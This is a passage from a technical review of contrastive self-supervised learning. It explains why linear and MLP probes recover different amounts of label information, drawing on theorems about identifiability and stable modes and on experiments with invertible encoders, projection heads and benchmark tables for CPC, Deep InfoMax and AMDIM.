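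*Beyond Separability* (HaoChen, Wei and colleagues, 2022), a follow-up, extends this to labels that group several clusters. In its example, a linear classifier is trained on labeled Brittany dogs and Persian cats, then applied to bulldogs and tabby cats, for which it had no labels. The paper proves that a suitably constructed linear classifier works on the new breeds if views of bulldogs are more strongly connected to Brittanys than to Persians, and views of tabbies are more strongly connected to Persians than to Brittanys.

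### Recovery up to a linear map

Another group of theorems concerns the features themselves. Roeder, Metz and Kingma (2020), in *On Linear Identifiability of Learned Representations*, consider two models with bilinear scores and features of the same dimension $M$. If the models assign identical probabilities to the candidates, their log odds for any two targets must agree. With $v$ and $v^*$ for the target vectors, which here absorb $W$, and $z$ and $z^*$ for the features,

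$$\big(v(a)-v(b)\big)^\top z=\big(v^*(a)-v^*(b)\big)^\top z^*.$$

Stacking $M$ such equations with linearly independent difference vectors gives $z=Az^*$ for an invertible matrix $A$. The proof requires at least $M+1$ sufficiently varied targets and applies to CPC, among other models.

An invertible linear map doesn't change the probe gap, so under these conditions retraining from a different random start would give the same gap. But the theorem doesn't determine whether there is a gap, since both models could encode a label nonlinearly.

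Zimmermann and co-authors (2021) proved a stronger result about the hidden factors that generate the data. They assume that each item corresponds to a point on a sphere and that these points are spread uniformly. The partner $h'$ of a point $h$ has density proportional to $\exp(\kappa\,h^\top h')$, so nearby points are more likely but every point is possible. If different points always produce different inputs, the encoder is flexible enough, and the number of negatives is unlimited, then minimising InfoNCE recovers the points up to a rotation or reflection. A linear probe can then read off each coordinate, but not a label that depends on whether two coordinates have the same sign.

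Real augmentations rarely vary every factor. In *The Loss Is Not Enough*, Zaliaduonis, Putzky and colleagues (2026) prove that if the two views always agree on some coordinates, a distorted map of the sphere achieves a lower loss than any rotation. Slightly shrinking the coordinates that vary lowers the loss by bringing the two views closer together, and this outweighs the increase from spreading the features less evenly.

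They tested this on a three-dimensional sphere with five ways of turning points into inputs. When all coordinates varied, linear regression on the features of an MLP encoder explained at least 99 percent of the variance in the true coordinates. When they held one coordinate fixed within each pair, the explained variance fell to between 5 and 25 percent for four of the five, and to an unstable 72 percent for the other. Encoders built to invert the generating process brought it back to at least 88 percent in the four cases where one was available. These figures measure only linear recovery, so a low value could mean that the encoder lost the coordinates or that it encoded them nonlinearly.

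### Guarantees that ignore the encoder can be empty

The class and cluster bounds depend on the data, the loss and the number of features, but not on the encoder's architecture. Saunshi, Ash and colleagues (2022) argue in *Understanding Contrastive Learning Requires Incorporating Inductive Biases* that such bounds may guarantee nothing in practice. Suppose no two photographs can produce the same view. The loss then encourages the encoder to place photographs apart, but randomly reassigning the vectors among the photographs scrambles the classes without changing the loss. If there are far more photographs than feature dimensions, some such reassignment leaves linear probes close to chance. A small MLP probe would probably do little better on new photographs, so the probe gap would also be small.

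Saunshi and colleagues illustrate this with inputs that are lists of +1s and −1s. The label depends linearly on the first few entries, and augmentation shrinks all the other entries by a random factor.

| Encoder | Contrastive loss | Linear accuracy (%) |
|---|---|---|
| Best case, constructed by hand | 4.939 | 100 |
| Worst case, constructed by hand | 4.939 | 50 |
| MLP | 5.039 | 74.1 |
| MLP with weight decay | 5.040 | 89.5 |
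| Linear | 5.134 | 99.5 |

The first two encoders have the same loss but very different accuracies. Among the trained encoders, the one with the highest loss gives the best features. A linear encoder can't represent the worst-case solution. For a simple version of this task with the spectral loss, Saunshi and colleagues prove that a linear encoder's classification error is at most a multiple of its excess loss.

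Real augmentations may be close to this situation. Given an augmented view of one of 5,000 CIFAR-10 photographs of the same class, a trained network identified the original photograph more than 99.5 percent of the time. Saunshi and colleagues prove that if such a network has error rate $e$ and there are far more photographs than features, then $\nu_{d+1}$ is at most about $2e$. With an error rate of 0.5 percent across the whole dataset, $\nu_{d+1}$ would be at most about 0.01. Ignoring its constant, the spectral bound would then be at least $100\alpha$, which is useless unless the views obscure the class well under 1 percent of the time.

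They also gave each photograph a few pseudorandom pixels that identify it in every view. With these pixels, a vision transformer and an MLP-Mixer reached much lower contrastive losses than a ResNet but were close to chance at classification. The ResNet's features still classified the photographs well. This is strong evidence that a low loss alone doesn't explain good linear probe results.

Later theory also accounts for the encoder. HaoChen and Ma (2022), in *A Theoretical Study of Inductive Biases in Contrastive Learning*, show that an encoder of limited capacity recovers the clusters that suit its architecture but not others. Their theory therefore also covers features with far fewer dimensions than the data has clusters.

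Wen and Li (2021), in *Toward Understanding the Feature Learning Process of Self-supervised Contrastive Learning*, had already analysed how a network with one hidden layer trains. Their inputs combine a few meaningful signals with much larger noise. Without augmentation, the network learns mostly the noise. If one view keeps a random half of the input coordinates and the other view keeps the rest, the noise in the two views is unrelated, so the network learns the signals. Colour distortion plays a similar role in SimCLR.

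### Stable modes and captured posterior energy

These theorems give conditions under which a linear probe succeeds, but they don't provide a way to calculate how well it will do on one label compared with another. Luthra, Bryant and colleagues (2026), in *Which Tasks Survive Self-Supervised Learning?*, derive an exact formula for this, though for an objective without negatives. The objective maximises the agreement between two views' features:

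$$\max_F\ \mathbb{E}\big[F(X)^\top F(X')\big]$$

A whitening constraint requires every feature to have mean 0 and variance 1 and no two features to be correlated.

The solution depends on the two-view operator $T$. It takes any function $f$ of a view and returns the function's expected value on the other view:

$$(Tf)(x)=\mathbb{E}\big[f(X')\mid X=x\big]$$

Applying $T$ to some functions only multiplies them by a constant, so that $T\psi_j=\lambda_j\psi_j$. Luthra and colleagues call these functions modes. If $\psi_j$ has mean 0 and variance 1, $\lambda_j$ is the correlation between its values on the two views, so it measures how stable the mode is. A mode with $\lambda_j=1$ always has the same value on both views, while a mode with $\lambda_j=0$ has uncorrelated values.

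The modes are uncorrelated, so an encoder with $r$ features can increase its agreement only by using modes that are more stable. Its maximum agreement is $\lambda_1+\dots+\lambda_r$, the sum of the $r$ largest stabilities. If mode $r$ is strictly more stable than mode $r+1$, the features of every optimal encoder span the same space as the $r$ most stable modes. Each feature is then a weighted sum of these modes, and each of these modes is a weighted sum of the features.

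Now take a label $Y$ that is +1 or −1 with equal probability. Its posterior score, $\eta(x)=\mathbb{E}[Y\mid X=x]$, is the best squared-error prediction from a single view. Luthra and colleagues define the captured posterior energy $B$ as the part of this score that lies in the span of the features. For an optimal encoder it is

$$B=\sum_{j=1}^{r}\beta_j^2, \qquad \beta_j=\mathbb{E}\big[\eta(X)\,\psi_j(X)\big].$$

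A linear probe fitted by squared error recovers exactly this part of the posterior score. Its mean squared error is $1-B$, so $B$ is the share of the label's variance that it explains. An unrestricted decoder that sees the whole view can explain a share of $\mathbb{E}[\eta(X)^2]$, which is less than 1 if the view doesn't fully determine the label.

The difference between $\mathbb{E}[\eta(X)^2]$ and $B$ combines information that the features encode nonlinearly, which an MLP probe could recover, with information that the encoder has discarded, so it is not the probe gap. $B$ also describes a squared-error fit, and a different linear classifier on the same features can be more accurate, as in the XOR example.

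Luthra and colleagues also use $B$ to bound the error of a classifier that assigns each item to the nearer of two class averages. With $m$ labelled examples per class, the error is at most

$$1-B+\frac{r-B}{m}+\frac{1-B}{1-B+2mB}.$$

If $B=0.9$, $r=10$ and $m=100$, the bound is about 0.19. Adding features can raise $B$, but it also increases the second term, so a wider representation may need more labelled examples.

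### Tests on face photographs

Luthra and colleagues tested the theory on CelebA, which has about 203,000 celebrity photographs labeled with 40 yes/no attributes, such as whether the person is smiling. They trained one encoder on these photographs with W-MSE, a whitening method, and another with VICReg. They also used published VICReg, Barlow Twins and I-JEPA encoders trained on ImageNet. None of these methods uses negatives, so the results are not direct evidence about SimCLR or CPC.

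For each encoder, they estimated the stable directions from unlabelled pairs of augmented photographs, kept the first $r$ and whitened them. They then estimated $B$ for each attribute with

$$\hat B=\hat\beta^\top\hat G^{-1}\hat\beta,$$

where $\hat\beta$ is the average of the label times the features and $\hat G$ is the average of $FF^\top$. The inverse corrects for whitening that is not exact in a finite sample.

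The attributes differed widely. For the easiest ones, $B$ came close to 1 at moderate values of $r$, while the average over all 40 stayed lower. An encoder can therefore make one attribute linearly decodable even when a linear probe can recover little of another. The trained encoders also captured more than randomly initialised ones over a broad range of $r$.

In another test, they used the formula $(1-B)/(2B)$ to predict how much each class varies along the line between the two class averages, relative to the squared distance between them. Predictions from one half of the training photographs closely matched measurements on the other half, over more than two orders of magnitude. But the formula holds for any whitened features, including those of an untrained network, so the match doesn't show that training selects the most stable modes.

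A third test addresses that claim more directly. Luthra and colleagues compared $B$ for an encoder's full features with $B$ for its stable directions alone, which they chose without labels. For the ImageNet encoders, the median difference was below 0.05, although the stable directions made up only 763 of 2,048 dimensions for VICReg, 806 of 2,048 for Barlow Twins and 263 of 1,280 for I-JEPA. So most of what a linear probe could learn about the attributes was in directions that are stable across views. For the two encoders trained on CelebA, the selected directions covered nearly all of the available space, so close agreement was expected. The I-JEPA result is also indirect, because the researchers estimated its stable directions from augmented pairs, while I-JEPA trains on masked images.

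The link to contrastive learning is strongest for the spectral loss. *Beyond Separability* shows that this loss equals, up to a constant, the squared distance between paired features plus a penalty for departing from whitening. Luthra and colleagues analyse a similar penalty and find that it selects the same stable modes but rescales them. The rescaling makes no difference to the best linear probe. The original spectral loss doesn't require the features to have mean 0, so it uses one extra dimension for a constant.

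### An illustration with three factors

An invented example shows how stability can create a probe gap. Suppose each view has three independent factors, $x_1$, $x_2$ and $x_3$, each equally likely to be +1 or −1. Between the two views of an item, the factors have correlations of 0.9, 0.8 and 0.75, so the first factor agrees in 95 percent of pairs.

Products of factors are also modes. Because the factors are independent, the stability of $x_1x_2$ is $0.9\times0.8=0.72$. The other products, $x_1x_3$, $x_2x_3$ and $x_1x_2x_3$, have stabilities of 0.675, 0.6 and 0.54.

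An optimal whitened encoder with three features keeps the three factors, because the least stable factor has stability 0.75 and the product $x_1x_2$ has only 0.72. If the label is $x_1x_2$, it is uncorrelated with each factor, so $B=0$ and the fitted linear probe is at chance. The features still determine the label, so an MLP probe can be right every time, and the gap between the two probes is as large as possible. With a fourth feature, the encoder adds $x_1x_2$, the next most stable mode. $B$ then rises to 1, and the gap closes because the linear probe is also right every time.

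When $B=0$, the MLP probe doesn't always outperform the linear probe. Suppose the views also contain a fourth independent factor with a stability of 0.5. An encoder with three features drops it, and since the remaining factors carry no information about it, the MLP probe is at chance too. Both this factor and $x_1x_2$ have $B=0$, but the encoder discards only the information about this factor.

InfoNCE treats the original three-factor example differently. Let $t_1$, $t_2$ and $t_3$ be the factors of the target view. The density ratio is

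$$r=(1+0.9\,t_1x_1)(1+0.8\,t_2x_2)(1+0.75\,t_3x_3).$$

Multiplying this out produces the term $0.72\,t_1t_2x_1x_2$, so a loss that makes the ratio itself bilinear needs $x_1x_2$ as a feature. The logarithm has no such term:

$$\log r=\text{constant}+1.47\,t_1x_1+1.10\,t_2x_2+0.97\,t_3x_3$$

Three features are therefore enough to reach the lowest possible InfoNCE loss with the CPC score. The cosine score can also reach it, at a temperature of about 0.28 and with suitably scaled features. The encoder may use a fourth feature for $x_1x_2$, but a fourth feature can't lower the loss any further, so under InfoNCE the probe gap can persist however many features the encoder has.

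## Controlled experiments: holding the information fixed

When a linear probe does badly on a trained encoder's features, the label information may be missing, or it may be present in a form the probe can't use. Some experiments are designed to distinguish these cases. They either use an encoder that cannot lose information, or generate inputs from a few known factors and check which ones a decoder can recover.

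### Invertible encoders on half a digit

Tschannen and colleagues used MNIST, which consists of small greyscale images of handwritten digits. The two views were the top and bottom halves of each image, 392 pixels each. The probe predicted the digit from the features of the top half alone. A linear classifier on the raw pixels of the top half gets about 85 percent right, while a small MLP or convolutional network trained on the same pixels gets about 94 percent. So the top half contains enough information for at least 94 percent accuracy, but a linear classifier on the pixels does not decode all of it.

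They then trained an encoder that is invertible by design, a RealNVP network with 30 coupling layers. A coupling layer splits its input into two parts, $a$ and $b$, and outputs

$$(a,\; b + m(a)),$$

where $m$ is an MLP. However complicated $m$ is, subtracting $m(a)$ from the second part restores the input. A stack of such layers therefore keeps all the information in the pixels, whatever its weights. If contrastive training simply maximised mutual information between the views, it would have nothing to do here, because every choice of weights is already optimal.

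Yet training with InfoNCE raised the linear probe's accuracy above the pixel baseline. The estimate of mutual information, $\log N - \mathcal{L}$, also rose, although the true value could not change. The same happened with NWJ, another lower bound on mutual information. This is probably because the estimate depends on how the model scores pairs. Tschannen and colleagues scored them with a bilinear function, which can use only some of the information in the representations, so the encoder raises the estimate by putting more of that information in a form the function can use.

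Training can also lower a linear probe's accuracy without removing information. In another run, they trained a RealNVP encoder against a linear classifier. The classifier learned to predict the digit from the features, while the encoder learned to push the classifier's output toward equal probabilities for all ten digits. The encoder barely changed the pixels at first, so a separately trained linear probe started at the 85 percent baseline, then fell below it. Missing information cannot explain the drop, because a decoder of unlimited power could still invert the encoder and apply the 94 percent network to the recovered pixels.

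These two encoders prove, even on a small dataset, that linear decodability can vary while the information stays fixed. But results on half-digits give little indication of how much it would vary for photographs. Tschannen and colleagues also fitted only linear probes to the trained features, so the gap between linear and MLP probes is unknown. An MLP probe might have recovered most of the accuracy that the linear probe lost with the adversarial encoder, or very little, since one hidden layer may not be able to undo 30 coupling layers.

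### Simple scores, tight bounds and encoder architecture

Most encoders can discard information. To test whether contrastive training makes them do so, Tschannen and colleagues added the same faint random noise to both halves of each digit image. Because both halves shared this noise, an encoder that maximised mutual information would preserve it. They used an MLP encoder that started close to the identity function, which preserves everything. During training, linear accuracy rose while the encoder became steadily harder to invert, stretching some small changes in the input far more than others. This suggests that it was suppressing much of the noise, which makes the digits easier to classify but lowers mutual information.

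They also varied the score. The bilinear score was the simplest. A separable score passed each view's features through its own small MLP and took the inner product of the results, and an MLP score fed both feature vectors into one network. A more flexible score allows a tighter bound on mutual information, and with NWJ the MLP score gave the highest estimate, but linear classifiers were barely more accurate on its features than on raw pixels. The bilinear score gave the lowest NWJ estimate and the best linear accuracy. With InfoNCE, all three scores came close to the maximum possible estimate at a batch size of 128, about 4.85 nats, so the evidence about looser bounds comes from NWJ.

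A plausible reason is that a flexible score can do the decoding itself. An MLP that compares two views can use the digit's identity in almost any form, so training puts little pressure on the encoder to simplify it. Tschannen and colleagues suggest viewing contrastive learning as metric learning, which trains features so that distances between them are meaningful. A simple score is an advantage under that view.

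The encoder's architecture mattered too. They trained an MLP encoder and a convolutional encoder of similar size until both reached the same estimate of mutual information, either 2 or 4 nats. A linear probe performed clearly better on the convolutional encoder's features. Both architectures reached about 94 percent accuracy when trained with labels, so the difference does not come from one being generally weaker at the task. This result is consistent with Saunshi and colleagues' argument that the loss alone cannot explain good features.

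The estimate can exceed the true mutual information when the negatives are not independent, because the InfoNCE and NWJ bounds assume that they are. In a test with two correlated random numbers, whose true mutual information was about 0.02 nats, both bounds gave higher estimates when all the pairs in a batch shared a random component. Practical methods often break the independence assumption. CPC, for example, worked better on speech when the negatives came from the same speaker.

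### Transformations before and after the projection head

Nobody can list everything a photograph contains, but the experimenter knows how the training program altered it. Chen and colleagues used this knowledge in four tests on SimCLR, including the rotation test. In the other three, they trained MLPs to detect greyscale conversion, the addition of noise, or an edge-detecting Sobel filter. The representation $z$ and the head's output both had 2,048 numbers in these tests, so a narrower output can't explain the differences.

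| What the MLP had to tell apart | Chance (%) | Accuracy on $z$ (%) | Accuracy on the head's output (%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Colour or greyscale | 80 | 99.3 | 97.4 |
| Four rotations | 25 | 67.6 | 25.6 |
| Original or with added noise | 50 | 99.5 | 59.6 |
| Original or Sobel-filtered | 50 | 96.6 | 56.3 |

Chance accuracy for classifying views as colour or greyscale is 80 percent, because the training program turns only a fifth of them grey. A probe on the head's output still identifies greyscale images almost perfectly, so training did not remove information about every transformation it was supposed to.

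An MLP suits this test because the question is whether information is present. If a linear probe had scored 25.6 percent on rotation, the head might still have encoded rotation nonlinearly, but the MLP's low score makes that less likely. High scores on $z$ show that the information is present but not in what form, because Chen and colleagues did not report linear probes for the same labels.

Part of the pattern follows from the architecture. Write the head as $W_2\,\mathrm{relu}(W_1z)$. A linear probe on its output computes

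$$C\,W_2\,\mathrm{relu}(W_1 z) + b,$$

which is an MLP probe on $z$. If its hidden layer is as wide as the head's, the best MLP probe on $z$ therefore cannot do worse in log loss than the best linear probe on the head's output. No such rule applies to a linear probe on $z$, because it has no hidden layer. The lead of more than ten points that linear probes on $z$ have in classifying ImageNet photographs is thus an empirical result about how $z$ encodes the class.

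The head also affects how well the encoder learns. Linear accuracy on $z$ was about 3 points higher after training with a nonlinear head than with a linear one, and more than 10 points higher than with no head. A nonlinear head works much like the separable score in the MNIST experiments, but there the simpler bilinear score did better. The best score for producing linearly decodable features therefore seems to depend on the data and the encoder.

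### Why the layer before the head is easier to use

Chen and colleagues attributed the advantage of $z$ to information that the head discards. Xue, Gan and colleagues (2024), in *Investigating the Benefits of Projection Head for Representation Learning*, give an explanation that does not always require a loss of information. They analyse a linear encoder followed by a linear head. Under standard assumptions about training, the head scales each feature by the same factor as the encoder, so a feature with weight $\gamma$ in the encoder's output has weight $\gamma^2$ after the head. For example, features with weights of 1 and 0.1 before the head have weights of 1 and 0.01 after it. A linear probe could undo this rescaling with unlimited labelled data, but when data is limited, a label that depends on the weaker feature is harder to learn after the head.

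Xue and colleagues prove that, in a nonlinear network with suitable starting weights, a feature that augmentation completely randomises can vanish from the head's output and still be present before the head. The result does not hold with weight decay, a penalty that gradually shrinks weights, although the small penalties used in practice have little effect over a normal training run.

In one experiment, researchers pasted MNIST digits onto CIFAR-10 photographs and trained a ResNet-18 with the SimCLR loss. The augmentation sometimes removed the digit from one of the two views, which discouraged the network from encoding it. The more often this happened, the better a linear probe classified plain digits from features taken before the projection head than from features taken after it.

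In a comparison of training methods on this dataset, a linear probe reached 77.0 percent on the encoder trained without a head and 97.3 percent on the one trained with a head. Replacing the trained head with a fixed rule also gave 97.3 percent. The rule divides the second feature by a constant $\kappa$ greater than 1, the third by $\kappa^2$, and so on. The rule is invertible, so a head can help the encoder without destroying information, although this rule shrinks the last features almost to zero. Because the probes were linear, the experiment does not show whether the encoder trained without a head had lost information about the digits or encoded it nonlinearly.

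More recent papers emphasise different functions of the head. Ouyang, Hu and colleagues (2025), in *Projection Head is Secretly an Information Bottleneck*, argue that a good head filters out information irrelevant to the contrastive objective. Chaudhry (2026), in *The Geometry of Projection Heads*, describes the head as a buffer that protects the encoder. For example, training with colour distortion and no head would push the encoder to ignore colour, even if a later task is to identify cat breeds by coat colour. With a head, the encoder can keep colour while the head flattens the directions in which colour distortion moves the features. Chaudhry's mathematical argument covers small, continuous changes, so it fits colour shifts better than the quarter-turn rotations in SimCLR's test.

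Manna, Mandal and colleagues (2026), in *On the Role of the Projector in Contrastive Self-Supervised Learning*, study dimensional collapse, in which features vary noticeably in only some of the available directions. Treating layers as linear, they find that the collapse occurs mainly in the last layer, whose output enters the loss. Without a projection head, this layer is part of the encoder. Regularising only the last layer's weights raised SimCLR's accuracy by more than one percentage point on ImageNet100, a 100-class subset of ImageNet. This supports their account, but a gain of that size does not rule out the other explanations.

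### Known factors and two kinds of regression

Synthetic data allow a more direct comparison, because the experimenter knows the value of every factor behind each input. *Self-Supervised Learning with Data Augmentations Provably Isolates Content from Style* (von Kügelgen et al., 2021) divides these factors into content, which is always the same in both views, and style, which can change. It proves that, under certain assumptions, an encoder that aligns the two views while spreading its features as widely as possible recovers all of the content and nothing else. But the encoder may recover a smooth, invertible distortion of the content, so the proof does not guarantee that a linear probe will work.

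They first tested this with five content and five style factors, mixed by a three-layer network. They trained an encoder with five outputs and then predicted each factor from its features, once with linear regression and once with kernel ridge regression, a nonlinear method that plays the role of the MLP probe here. The measure is

$$R^2 = 1 - \frac{\text{squared error of the predictions}}{\text{squared error of always predicting the mean}},$$

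which is 1 for perfect predictions and 0 for predictions no better than the mean. In four versions of the experiment, $R^2$ for content was 0.98 to 1.00 with nonlinear regression and 0.97 to 1.00 with linear regression. So there was almost no gap, although the theorem would have allowed a large one.

Style scored at most 0.07 with either method when all the factors were independent, but 0.80 and 0.78 when style depended on content. This can happen even if the encoder does not encode style separately, because a probe can partly infer style from content. A high score for a factor therefore does not prove that the encoder represents that factor itself.

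Images gave a different result. Von Kügelgen and colleagues rendered scenes with one of seven objects, such as a teapot or a hare, and ten continuous factors, including the object's position and rotation and the hues of the object, spotlight and background. They trained a ResNet-18 with InfoNCE and measured $R^2$ at the eight-dimensional output, where the loss applies, and at the 100-dimensional layer before it, which corresponds to the layer before a projection head. The table shows selected factors. "Hues changed" means that the second view was the same scene rendered again with new hues. The other rows use ordinary image augmentations.

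| How the views differ | Factor | Output, nonlinear | Output, linear | Earlier layer, nonlinear | Earlier layer, linear |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Small crops | Background hue | 1.00 | 0.17 | 1.00 | 0.99 |
| Large crops | Object hue | 0.87 | 0.51 | 0.88 | 0.82 |
| Large crops and colour distortion | Object rotation, mean of three angles | 0.74 | 0.18 | 0.87 | 0.58 |
| Small crops and colour distortion | Spotlight position | 0.93 | 0.80 | 0.97 | 0.90 |
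| Hues changed | Object position, z-axis | 0.15 | 0.00 | 0.88 | 0.60 |
| Small crops | Spotlight hue | 0.00 | 0.00 | 0.00 | −0.01 |

Background hue under small crops is the clearest example of a gap between linear and nonlinear probes that comes only from how the information is encoded. Nonlinear regression recovers the hue perfectly from the output, but linear regression explains only 17 percent of its variance. At the earlier layer, the linear score is 0.99, so the last layer kept the hue but made it much harder to decode linearly. This is possibly because small crops leave the encoder little besides the background hue to match. The loss favors features spread over the surface of a sphere, and spreading a single number over a sphere requires bending the line of possible values into a curve.

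By contrast, the last layer does seem to discard information about z-axis position. Even nonlinear regression recovers little of it from the output, but reaches 0.88 at the earlier layer. Neither method finds spotlight hue in either layer when crops are small.

The gap between linear and nonlinear regression sometimes remains at the earlier layer. With large crops and colour distortion, nonlinear regression explains 87 percent of the variance in object rotation and linear regression explains 58 percent. With small crops and colour distortion, the combination closest to SimCLR's, they explain 80 and 50 percent. The earlier layer also has more than twelve times as many features as the output, so some of the improvement in the linear scores may come from its width.

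Von Kügelgen and colleagues use these results to dispute Chen and colleagues' explanation of the projection head. They argue that the earlier layer is more useful because it preserves content that the output loses, such as the z-axis position, not because it preserves style. Their numbers only partly support this. When they changed both positions and hues between views, the spotlight's position was style, but its nonlinear $R^2$ was 0.07 at the output and 0.75 at the earlier layer. Under small crops and colour distortion, the $R^2$ for background hue similarly rose from 0.02 to 0.58. The earlier layer evidently preserves some content and some style, and Chen and colleagues' test, which held the width constant, remains good evidence that a head can remove style.

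Von Kügelgen and colleagues used only a linear classifier to predict the object's class. Its accuracy at the output was 42 percent with colour distortion alone, 28 percent with large crops alone and 97 percent with both. They suspect that the encoder learns shortcuts instead of shape when trained with a single augmentation. Because they didn't also use a nonlinear classifier, the low scores don't show whether the class information was missing or only hard to decode linearly.

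Later studies often use only one kind of readout for a given factor. *Identifiability Results for Multimodal Contrastive Learning* (Daunhawer et al., 2023) extended the theory to pairs from different sources, such as an image and a caption. In simulations, nonlinear regression predicted content with an $R^2$ of at least 0.95 and source-specific factors with an $R^2$ of 0.00. For discrete factors in image-text pairs, the study used an MLP with one hidden layer. Object shape and position were easy to recover as long as the encoder had enough outputs. These scores show that contrastive training preserves what the two sources share, but they don't show whether a linear probe could decode it.

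Zaliaduonis and colleagues' linear scores fell sharply when one coordinate never varied between views. They also report the mean correlation coefficient, which pairs each true factor with a different feature and averages the strength of the correlations. Like linear $R^2$, it can be low even when the features determine every factor. The drop in linear scores contrasts with von Kügelgen and colleagues' simulations, where linear recovery of unchanging content was near-perfect. The two studies differ in the distribution of the factors and in what the features are meant to recover, so it isn't clear which difference matters.

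A theorem can sometimes show in advance that information is linearly decodable. *Provable Affine Identifiability of Nonlinear CCA under Latent Distributional Priors* (2025) gives conditions under which nonlinear canonical correlation analysis, a related method that maximises the correlation between two views' features, recovers the hidden factors up to a linear map and a constant. Under those conditions, linear regression can recover each factor exactly, so a nonlinear readout cannot do better.

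## Measurements on speech and image benchmarks

For real recordings or photographs, nobody knows in advance how much label information an encoder's features hold. It therefore helps to compare both probes' accuracy with other figures, such as the accuracy of an untrained encoder or of the same network trained with labels. The early comparisons, from 2018 to 2020, used encoders much weaker than later ones, but they remain some of the most direct evidence on contrastive features.

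### Two labels from the same speech features

Van den Oord and colleagues trained a CPC encoder on 100 hours of LibriSpeech, a collection of English read aloud. A convolutional network turns the sound wave into one vector every 10 milliseconds, and a recurrent network summarises the recording so far in 256 numbers. The model is trained to use that summary to pick out the true vector for each of the next 12 steps (120 milliseconds). After training, they froze both networks and fitted probes to predict the phone, or speech sound, at that moment and the speaker's identity from the 256 numbers.

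| Features and classifier | Phone, 41 classes (%) | Speaker, 251 classes (%) |
|---|---|---|
| Untrained network, linear probe | 27.6 | 1.9 |
| MFCCs (a standard hand-designed summary of the sound spectrum), linear probe | 39.7 | 17.6 |
| CPC, linear probe | 64.6 | 97.4 |
| CPC, MLP probe | 72.5 | not reported |
| Same architecture trained with labels | 74.6 | 98.5 |

On phone classification, the linear probe scores 10 points below the network trained with labels, and adding a hidden layer to the probe recovers 7.9 of them. Most of the shortfall therefore seems to come from the form in which CPC encodes phones. On speaker classification, the linear probe is wrong 2.6 percent of the time, so no MLP probe could beat it by more than 2.6 points. Both tasks use the same 256 features, so the size of the gap between linear and MLP probes depends on the label as well as the encoder.

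One possible reason is that the speaker stays the same throughout a recording, while the phone often changes within 120 milliseconds. This makes the speaker the more stable property across CPC's training pairs, and according to the theory of stable modes, stable properties are easier to decode linearly. The choice of negatives may also matter. By default, they include recordings of other speakers, so information about the voice helps rule out wrong candidates. When van den Oord and colleagues took negatives only from the same speaker, the linear probe's phone accuracy rose slightly, to 65.5 percent. They did not report speaker accuracy for that encoder, which would have tested this explanation.

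How far ahead the encoder was trained to predict had a much larger effect. An encoder trained to predict only two steps ahead gave a linear phone accuracy of 28.5 percent, barely better than an untrained network. Without an MLP probe on that encoder, we can't tell whether it had discarded the phone information or encoded it nonlinearly. The 7.9-point gap is also somewhat uncertain, since the paper gives neither the width of the hidden layer nor results from repeated runs.

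### Deep InfoMax, layer by layer

*Learning Deep Representations by Mutual Information Estimation and Maximization* (Hjelm, Fedorov and colleagues, 2018) introduced Deep InfoMax. Its encoder computes features for each patch of an image and then a summary vector for the whole image. In the version that works best for classification, training raises the score of a summary when it is paired with patches of its own image and lowers the score when it is paired with patches of other images.

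Linear accuracy alone can understate how much the features reveal about the label, so the paper pairs a linear support vector machine (SVM), which separates classes by the widest margin, with an MLP probe of 200 hidden units. The table shows the CIFAR-10 results. The MLP column covers three versions of the training loss, but the paper gives SVM scores for only one, which it doesn't name, so the gap between the SVM and MLP scores is given as a range.

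| Layer | Linear SVM (%) | MLP probe (%) | Gap (points) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Last convolutional layer | 63.3 | 72.7 to 75.2 | 9.4 to 12.0 |
| Fully connected layer, 1,024 features | 54.1 | 70.6 to 75.6 | 16.5 to 21.5 |
| Summary vector, 64 features | 49.6 | 64.7 to 69.1 | 15.1 to 19.5 |

Linear accuracy falls by about 9 points from the convolutional layer to the fully connected layer, but MLP accuracy changes by at most 2 points. The fully connected layer apparently keeps most of the class information in a form that is harder to decode linearly. From the fully connected layer to the summary vector, MLP accuracy also falls, by 6 to 7 points, so that step probably discards some information or encodes it in a form that an MLP with 200 hidden units cannot decode.

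Hjelm and colleagues also estimated the mutual information between images and summary vectors. Training on patches and whole images together raised the estimate from 45 to 102 but cut the SVM's accuracy on the summary vector from 49.6 to 18.6 percent. Such estimates are rough, but the result fits the experiments with invertible encoders, in which linear accuracy changed while the true mutual information stayed constant.

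Besides the hidden layer, the SVM and MLP behind these scores differ in their loss and in the MLP's use of dropout, which randomly switches off units during training. Zhu, Zhang and Evans (2020) made a cleaner comparison in *Learning Adversarially Robust Representations via Worst-Case Mutual Information Maximization*. They trained their own Deep InfoMax encoder with 64 output features and fitted both probes to the same CIFAR-10 features. Over four trials, the linear probe averaged 47.0 percent and the MLP probe 58.8 percent, with standard deviations of about half a point or less. The 11.8-point gap is far too large to be explained by random variation in probe training.

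The paper is mainly about a variant of the method that keeps mutual information high even when an adversary slightly alters the pixels. On unaltered images, this variant raised linear accuracy to 50.3 percent and MLP accuracy to 62.5 percent, so the gap hardly changed. Stopping probe training at the best accuracy on altered images shrank the gap to 3.0 points, mostly because the MLP became much less accurate on unaltered ones.

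### AMDIM and the effect of training choices

A year after Deep InfoMax, the gap between linear and MLP probes was much smaller on a stronger encoder, AMDIM. *Learning Representations by Maximizing Mutual Information Across Views* (Bachman, Hjelm and Buchwalter, 2019) introduced AMDIM, which uses the InfoNCE loss to compare the summary vector of one augmented copy of an image with patch features from another copy, at several scales. On ImageNet, which has about 1.3 million training photographs in 1,000 classes, a linear probe on the frozen features reached 68.1 percent accuracy and an MLP probe reached 69.5 percent. The scores were 91.2 and 93.1 percent on CIFAR-10, and 70.2 and 72.8 percent on CIFAR-100.

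Bachman and colleagues also changed one part of the training at a time and ran both probes on each resulting encoder. They did this on ImageNet and on STL-10, a ten-class dataset with 5,000 labelled training images. These encoders were smaller than the best ImageNet model and trained for a third as long.

| Training | ImageNet, linear (%) | ImageNet, MLP (%) | ImageNet gap (points) | STL-10 gap (points) |
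|---|---|---|---|---|
| Stronger augmentation | 62.7 | 63.1 | 0.4 | 0.3 |
| Basic augmentation (the baseline) | 61.7 | 62.6 | 0.9 | 0.4 |
| Without colour jitter | 57.7 | 58.8 | 1.1 | 0.3 |
| Without random greyscale | 53.6 | 54.9 | 1.3 | 1.1 |
| Without multiscale prediction | 59.9 | 61.2 | 1.3 | 0.4 |
| Without random crops | 53.2 | 54.9 | 1.7 | 1.1 |
| Without stabilising terms | 57.2 | 59.5 | 2.3 | 0.3 |

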